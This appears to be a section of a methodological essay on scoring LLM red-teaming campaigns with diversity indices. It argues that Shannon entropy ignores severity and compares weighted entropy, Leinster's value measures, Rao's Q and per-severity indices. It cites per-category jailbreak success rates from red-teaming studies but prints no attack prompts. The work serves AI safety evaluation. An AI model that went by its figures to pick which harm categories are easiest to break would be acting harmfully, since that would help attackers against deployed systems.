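The function f is the same for every category. Swapping the shares of categories i and j only reorders two terms of the sum, f(pᵢ) and f(pⱼ), so the total stays the same. Any rearrangement is a series of such swaps, so H depends on the list of shares but not on which category has which share. Evenness and exp(H) depend only on H and K, so no rearrangement changes them either. The other Hill numbers and the Gini-Simpson index are also computed from a sum that applies one function to every share, so the same argument applies.

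In Ruby Teaming's results, none of the ten prompts for child sexual exploitation worked, while eight of the ten for intellectual property did. If those two rates were swapped, the model would produce material about the sexual abuse of children in eight cases out of ten and never infringe a copyright, but there would still be 81 successes, with an H of 2.281 and an evenness of 0.95. There are 277,200 different ways to assign the 11 published rates to the 11 categories, and all of them give the same evenness.

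Earlier in the process, Toh and colleagues used a judge model to pick the more severe of two violations. But the classifier that scored the finished archive only labelled each response as breaking the rules or not, so the evenness calculation had no information about severity.

Severity can also affect the counts through the definition of a finding. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the human annotator counted a response to a weapons or hacking request as a success if it gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work, but counted a fake news story only if it could plausibly cause harm. A rule like this makes findings easier to record in the more dangerous categories, which changes each category's share of the findings. H still doesn't measure severity, because a larger share for weapons can raise or lower H depending on how large the share already was.

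### Why the omission is deliberate

Defenders of H usually argue that it was built to measure spread, and that a measure of spread should not depend on what the categories are called. Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov (2017), in *Weighted entropy*, describe Shannon's formula as "context-free" and attribute much of its success to that property. The same formula works for letters, plankton and red-team findings because its only input is the share of items in each category.

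Leinster lists six properties that a diversity measure based only on shares ought to have. One is symmetry, which means that the order of the categories should make no difference. Adding an empty category should also make no difference, and small changes in the shares should have small effects. A community with only one category should have a diversity of 1. Combining several equally large communities that have the same shares but no species in common should give that many times the diversity of one. If the islands in a group share no species, and each becomes more diverse while its population stays the same, the group should not become less diverse. Leinster proves that only the Hill numbers have all six properties. A measure that registers severity therefore has to give up at least one of them or use information besides the shares.

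Ecologists accept that the index ignores how much each species matters. There are eight species of great ape, but more than 99.9% of all great apes are human, so the effective number of species, exp(H), is barely above one. That figure correctly describes the mix of great apes alive today, but it is a poor guide to how much the extinction of gorillas would matter, and a conservationist would need other information to judge that.

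Leaving severity out of the index also has a practical advantage. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a slur is worse than a leaked address can still calculate the same H from the same counts. To get the same result from an index that required severity weights, they would first have to agree on the weights.

Kelbert and colleagues also explain why leaving out context can be a drawback. Suppose someone hears about freak weather in a distant region and about a tree that has fallen on cars near their parking lot. If the two events were equally unlikely, the reports carry the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, but the second matters more to that person.

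### When it misleads

Leaving out severity doesn't matter when the categories are about equally bad, as they plausibly are for hate speech aimed at different ethnic groups. It also doesn't matter when the index is used only to check whether an attacker has become stuck in one category, since that is useful to know whatever the category is.

Problems arise when the categories range from rudeness to weapons and someone uses H to rank campaigns or sets it as a target. In the first worked example, with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 findings, suppose category A is help with weapons, while D and E are rudeness and bad jokes. The team has time to find 30 more failures.

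| Where the 30 extra findings fall | Counts | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| No extra findings | 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.72 |
| Rudeness and bad jokes, 15 each | 60, 20, 10, 20, 20 | 0.88 |
| Weapons | 90, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.62 |

So the team can raise its score by collecting easy, mild failures, and lowers it by continuing to work on weapons. The lower score would be fair if the 30 extra weapons findings only repeated a known weakness and perverse if they were 30 new ways to get dangerous help, but evenness is 0.62 in both cases.

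A severity figure next to the evenness score would show what the score leaves out, but many papers don't report one. Of the 76 papers that *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed, 66 reported success rates, 21 reported harm scores and 11 measured the diversity of the attacks.

### Weighting the findings by severity

The obvious repair is to count a severe finding more than once. Give each category a severity weight w and replace its share of the findings with its share of the total harm:

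sᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / Σ wⱼpⱼ

Weighting findings by severity can lower the index for a campaign that finds the most severe failures. Suppose a campaign has ten findings in each of five categories, so H is 1.609, the maximum for five categories. If one category is 100 times as severe as each of the other four, it accounts for 100/104, or 96%, of the harm, and each of the others accounts for about 1%. Calculated from these shares, H falls to 0.216, as if the campaign had found almost nothing but one kind of failure. If the campaign had missed the severe category, H would have been higher, at 1.386.

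The calculation measures how evenly the harm is spread across categories. A developer deciding what to fix first might find it useful to know that 96% of the harm comes from one category. But as a score for the testers, it rewards the wrong findings, because they would get the maximum only if they found 100 mild failures in each of the other categories for every severe one.

Weighted entropy applies the weight outside the logarithm instead. Casquilho and Matos (2024), in *Weighted Entropy*, trace it to a 1968 paper by Marianne Belis and Silviu Guiaşu, who wanted a measure of information that also reflected how much each event mattered to some goal. Guiaşu later suggested that ecologists could set the weights by a species' economic or conservation value. The formula is

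H_w = −Σ wᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H_w responds to the severity weights. In the example with ten findings per category, it rises from 1.609 when every weight is 1 to 33.5 when one category has a weight of 100. But −p ln p peaks when p is 1/e, or about 37%, so once the severe category's share of findings passes that point, any further increase lowers the category's own term.

The table keeps the 40 mild findings, ten in each of four categories, and varies the number of severe ones.

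| Severe findings | H from shares of harm | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0.216 | 33.5 |
| 23 | 0.110 | 38.0 |
| 160 | 0.021 | 18.5 |

With the first method, every severe finding lowers the score. Weighted entropy rises until severe findings make up slightly more than a third of the total, then falls. The campaign with 160 severe findings scores about half as high as the one with 23. If every finding were a severe failure in that one category, weighted entropy would be zero.

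A larger weight hardly moves the peak. Guiaşu derived the shares that maximize weighted entropy, and Casquilho and Matos prove that with three or more categories those shares all stay below 1/e. In the example, the maximizing share for the severe category is 36.5% when its weight is 100 and only 36.8% when its weight is a million.

*Disutility as a Probability* shows that weighted entropy can be restated in ordinary information theory by treating utilities or disutilities as probabilities. A similar restatement explains the peak here. Weighted entropy equals the average severity of a finding multiplied by an average surprise, −Σ sᵢ ln pᵢ, in which each category is weighted by its share of the harm. With ten severe findings, the average severity is 20.8 and the average surprise is 1.609. With 160, the average severity rises to 80.2, but severe findings are so common that the average surprise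 drops to 0.23. The formula mixes severity with surprise, but an evaluator has no reason to value a dangerous failure less because it is common.

Weighted entropy also lacks Shannon's branching property, the grouping rule that makes it easy to report results at two levels, as Aggarwal and Picard point out in *Functional Equations and Information Measures with Preference*. The rule can be kept only if a merged category's weight is the average weight of its findings, so the same category can have different weights in different campaigns. Suppose "weapons" combines a kind of failure with weight 100 and another with weight 1. The category would need a weight of 90.1 in a campaign that found nine of the first and one of the second, and 10.9 in a campaign with the opposite counts.

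### Giving each category a value

Leinster has a better-behaved answer. He gives each part of a community its own value v, such as how distinct a species is from its relatives, and asks what the value of the whole should be. Seven requirements, including symmetry and a version of the grouping rule, leave only one family of formulas:

V = (Σ pᵢ (vᵢ/pᵢ)^(1−q))^(1/(1−q))

As with the Hill numbers, q sets how much the rarer categories count. V is symmetric only in the sense that the order of the list doesn't matter. Swapping two categories' counts can change V, because each category keeps its own value. If every value is 1, V is the ordinary Hill number.

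With severity as the value, the limit at q = 1 is exp(H) multiplied by the geometric mean severity of the findings. If child sexual exploitation has a severity of 10 and Ruby's other ten categories have a severity of 1, V is 9.8 for the published results and 12.3 after the exchange with intellectual property. In the last table's campaigns, V rises with the number of severe findings, from 4.0 with none to 12.6 with ten and 86.6 with 160.

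But this version is also flawed, because reporting extra failures can lower a team's score. If the team had found only the ten severe failures, V would be 100. Finding 40 mild ones as well reduces it to 12.6, because they lower the geometric mean far more than they raise the effective number of categories.

The version at q = 0 avoids this, and it may be the most useful of the repairs. The shares cancel, leaving the sum of the severities of the categories with at least one finding. This sum is 100 for the ten severe failures alone, and the 40 mild ones raise it to 104. Exchanging Ruby's two categories raises it from 10 to 19. It can't fall when testers find something new, and it is easy to explain.

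It also has the usual weaknesses of a count. For example, a single mistake by the judge in the worst category could add 100 points. Someone has to choose the weights, which dominate the result. The score no longer measures evenness at all, so this fix replaces the Shannon-Wiener index instead of making it register severity.

### Distance is not severity

Rao's quadratic entropy adds information about the categories without using weights. It needs a distance dᵢⱼ between every pair:

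Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (Eguchi, 2026) describes Q as the expected dissimilarity between two individuals drawn at random. Q is much the same as the mean pairwise distance that red-teamers use for prompts.

Q can distinguish two campaigns with the same shares, but the distances measure how different the failures are, which has little to do with how bad they are. Suppose one campaign splits its findings equally between chemical and biological weapons, at distance 0.2, and another splits its findings equally between rudeness and copyright, at distance 1. Q is 0.1 for the first campaign and 0.5 for the second, because the second is more varied, even though its findings are much less alarming.

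An evaluator could try to make Q reflect severity by defining distance as a difference in severity. Eguchi shows that when the distance is the squared difference in some trait, Q is twice the variance of that trait. With grades from 1 to 5, a hundred findings at grade 5 would have a Q of zero, the same as a hundred at grade 1. Fifty findings at grade 1 and fifty at grade 5 would score 8, the highest possible. In a four-species example in *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024), Q is also highest when two species each make up half the community and the other two are absent. Testers aiming for a high Q would therefore have reason to ignore findings of middling severity.

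Using the severity levels themselves as the categories does not make the index register severity, because the index ignores which category each share belongs to. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, used GPT-4o to grade its test items by the harm they could lead to. GPT-4o rated 22.9% of them minor (reversible harm), 46.2% moderate (irreversible but not lethal) and 30.8% severe (lethal or catastrophic). The evenness of those shares is 0.96, and it would still be 0.96 if the minor and severe shares were swapped.

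### A separate index for each severity level

Paranjpe and Gore suggested calculating their index separately within severity groups, which is a much better idea than weighting. If all the findings in a group are about equally severe, ignoring severity does little damage. Grouping also requires only ranking the severity grades, so nobody has to decide how many times worse a bomb recipe is than an insult.

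Here is an invented campaign with 120 findings, 24 in each of five categories.

| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Hate | 17 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| Fraud | 15 | 8 | 1 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 14 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| Weapons | 6 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Findings | 70 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| Evenness | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The separate scores show that mild and moderate failures are spread evenly across categories, but most severe ones concern weapons. Overall evenness is still perfect because weapons had few mild findings, which offset its many severe ones. The overall score alone would therefore suggest that the system is equally weak everywhere.

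Combining the levels into one figure would hide severity again. Weighting each level's H by its number of findings gives an average of 1.49, or an evenness of 0.93. Only a twelfth of the findings are severe, so their H barely affects the average.

A report has to give the category counts alongside the evenness scores, because evenness would still be 0.40 if the eight severe weapons findings were in the hate category instead and weapons had none. This matters less within one severity level than across the whole campaign, but a developer still needs to know which category to fix.

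The main limit on the method is that severe findings are usually the scarcest, which makes their H imprecise. H for the ten severe findings is 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.15 using Paranjpe and Gore's standard error. That interval corresponds to an evenness between 0.08 and 0.72. The standard error for the mild findings is less than a seventh as large. Precision also fell with fewer episodes in Paranjpe and Gore's own trials, where the standard error was 0.008 for an arm of the breast cancer trial with 30,446 episodes, but 0.17 for the 45 metabolic episodes on 10 mg of empagliflozin.

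A few changes of grade can also change the score substantially. Suppose a second rater lowers two of the severe weapons findings to moderate and raises one moderate privacy finding to severe. The severe column becomes 1, 0, 1, 1 and 6, and its evenness rises from 0.40 to 0.62. The cutoff for "severe" matters too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* applied two cutoffs to one judge's scores from 1 to 5, and 4.6% of responses counted as successes at 3 or above, but only 1.3% at 5. An evaluator who reserves "severe" for the top grade may have very few findings to analyse.

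Evenness can't reach 1 when there are fewer severe findings than categories, whatever the testers do, and it has to be low when there are only one or two severe findings. On a list of five categories, two severe findings in different categories give an evenness of 0.43, and a single one gives zero.

The counts are more reliable. If severe failures were equally likely in all five categories, at least eight out of ten would fall in the same category only about once in 2,600 campaigns. So the concentration in weapons is probably real, provided the eight findings are independent and not variations on one successful prompt. The counts support this conclusion without any index. For a level with only ten findings, it would be reasonable to print the counts and omit the evenness.

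Grading should also include behaviour that falls short of a successful attack. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an AI agent's actions from 0 to 6, based on whether the action was reversible, whether it reached another party and whether it gave the agent more privileges. In tests of four models and two defences, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let information leak to another party through a tool it didn't filter. With no recorded successes, there are no shares from which to calculate H, so it is undefined, and no choice of severity levels would help unless someone had graded the leak.
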